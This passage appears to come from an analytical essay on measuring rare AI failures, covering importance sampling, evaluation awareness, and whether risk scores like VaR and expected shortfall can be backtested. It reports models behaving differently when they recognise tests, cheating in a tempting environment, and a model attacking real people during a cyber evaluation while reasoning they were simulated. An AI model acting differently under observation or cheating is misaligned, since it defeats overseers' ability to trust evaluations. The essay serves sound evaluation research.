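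With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across their tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say 500 samples can measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling cannot check the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. Even an event with probability 1 in 10,000 occurs on average once in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer.

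Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording one request to Qwen2.5 7B raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to risk in a deployment, but estimates for many wordings can be more useful. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings gave good predictions of the highest probabilities among the other 70%. The split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

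The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators would need the developer's help to use it on a closed model. It also depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate cannot fall much below 0.001, however many samples the evaluator takes. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length, so the savings may not apply to an agent that works on a network for hours.

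Bettels and Weber use importance sampling to estimate distortion risk measures in insurance models that are slow to run. They fit a fast approximation to a first batch of runs, use it to choose inputs likely to cause large losses, and reweight the results to correct for that choice. They allocate more runs to quantiles that h weights heavily and that are hard to estimate. Evaluators could do the same with a model of cyberattacks. This would reduce the error from simulating too few years, but not the error in the experts' estimates of attackers and damage.

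*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour, without finding any input that causes it, by modelling how activations vary from layer to layer. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active for 1% of inputs, the estimated probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1%. In the centre's experiments at the time, the approach had not beaten importance sampling.

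### What larger samples cannot repair

These sampling methods estimate how a model behaves on prompts like those in the test. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantee may not hold when the population of prompts changes, and Jones and colleagues leave such changes to later work. Attackers create such changes deliberately. Suppose the estimated failure rate is one in a million, but one in 10,000 prompts in actual use has a wording that was absent from the test and causes a failure half the time. The real failure rate is then about 50 times the estimate, and testing more prompts of the original kind would make the evaluator more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

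Trials are also less informative when they are not independent. An evaluator might create 1,000 trials from 25 rewordings of each of 40 tasks. If all the rewordings of a task succeed or fail together, the test has only 40 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test is 7% instead of 0.3%. ES at 0.99 could then be as high as M. Rewording often does change the outcome, so the correct limit would lie between the two.

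A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This need not change what a model does, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic audit in which test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

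The effect can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it calls a very tentative experiment, which placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

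Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

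A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI cyber evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

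The correction for test recognition depends on how often the model recognises tests, so multiplying every score by a fixed safety factor does not work. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 900 of 1,000 trials. Only the other 100 trials show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. If none of them fail, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is 3%, ten times the 0.3% implied by all 1,000 trials. If it recognises every trial, a clean result gives no limit. Importance sampling does not solve this, because it estimates how the model responds to the test prompt, including any clues that the prompt is a test.

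Better estimates of very small probabilities might still help. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model which hides harmful intentions during tests would occasionally fail to recognise that it was being tested. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour in tests would be tiny, but higher than that of a model without harmful intentions. An evaluator who could measure this difference could identify the model without catching it misbehaving. Nobody has shown that this works for current models.

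### Which scores can be checked

Once a developer has published a score, a regulator would like to compare it with the harm that occurs. In finance this is called backtesting. One approach uses a scoring rule, which penalizes each forecast based on the outcome. A risk measure is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only its true value gives the lowest expected penalty. Squared error does this for the mean. For VaR at 0.99, the penalty is 0.99 for each dollar of harm above the forecast and 0.01 for each dollar by which harm falls below it.

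Wang and Ziegel prove that the mean and quantiles such as VaR are the only elicitable distortion measures. Their proof starts from the fact that a forecast with the lowest expected penalty under each of two distributions also has the lowest under a 50/50 mixture of them. So if an elicitable measure gives two harm distributions the same score, it must give the mixture that score too.

ES fails this test. A harm of 10 that is certain to occur has an ES of 10 at the 0.95 level, and so does a 0.5% chance of a harm of 100. A fair coin toss between the two gives a 0.25% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 10, so the worst 5% of outcomes average 14.5. No scoring rule can give the best expected score to 10 in both original cases and to 14.5 in the mixture.

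To cover every h, Wang and Ziegel mix a certain harm of 1 with a two-valued harm that also scores 1. If the larger value of the second harm has probability s, and the mixture gives that harm weight w, the mixture scores 1 only if

h(s) = h(s) × h(1 − (1 − s)w) + (1 − h(s)) × h(sw)

This equation must hold for all s and w between 0 and 1. The only solutions are h(s) = s, which gives the mean, and functions that jump from 0 to 1, which give quantiles and the extremes. The square root, for example, fails at s = 0.25 and w = 0.5, where the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 0.57.

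Even VaR can be hard to check when harm takes only a few values. For deployment X at level 0.99, every forecast between $1 million and $100 million has the same expected penalty. Wang and Ziegel do not think this matters in practice for distributions with a positive density, which have a unique quantile. But harm from rare misuse may have large gaps between its possible values.

Wang and Ziegel say the conflict arises because comonotonic additivity concerns averages of quantiles, whereas elicitability concerns mixtures of probabilities. They regard both properties as useful and say the choice between them depends on the application.

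Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that ES is elicitable together with VaR. If a developer forecasts a VaR of v and a positive ES of e, and the harm turns out to be y, one suitable penalty is

[v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − τ)]/e + ln e

The expected value of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true ES. With v set to the true VaR, the whole penalty is lowest when e is the true ES. A regulator who wants to check ES should therefore require developers to publish VaR at the same level. The same approach works for a weighted average of ES at finitely many levels, if the developer publishes the quantile at each level. For other distortion functions, the regulator could ask for the whole survival function, since suitable scoring rules exist for complete distributions.

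### Checking a score against incidents

A suitable scoring rule favors the accurate forecast on average, but when harm is rare there are very few harmful outcomes to include in that average. For deployment X, VaR at 0.95 is $1 million and ES is $20.8 million. Suppose one developer publishes these figures and another publishes the same VaR with an ES of $10 million. In a year with a harm of $1 million or less, the penalty is 3.08 for the honest forecast and 2.40 for the low one. In a year with the $100 million loss, the penalties are 98 and 200. The honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 4.04 against 4.38, but the low one does better in 99 years out of 100. After ten years, the developer who published about half the correct ES would have a 90% chance of having the better record.

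Counting how often harm exceeds a published VaR has the same weakness. If the true chance of exceeding it is 5% a year instead of the stated 1%, there is still a 60% chance that harm never exceeds it in a decade. A bank that forecasts daily losses can compare forecasts with outcomes about 250 times a year, while a regulator checking annual harm can do so once, and the developer may replace the model before the year ends. Combining many deployments gives more comparisons, but they are not independent if the deployments share a model. Incidents that victims do not report would make every forecast look too high.

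A single catastrophe can be strong evidence against a low score. If a developer estimates the yearly chance of a loss above $100 million at one in a million and such a loss occurs in the first year, the estimate was almost certainly wrong. A few years without incidents are much weaker evidence for a low score, so a regulator should not relax a limit on that basis alone.

Checking forecasts of frequent events would be more informative. A developer could forecast how many prompts will get past a filter each week, or how often attackers will complete the first stage of an attack, and compare the forecasts with its logs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to see how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. Regular checks would reveal changes in prompts and errors in the estimated failure rates. They would not test the assumed damage from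 a successful attack or the probability of a common shock, which could account for most of the score.
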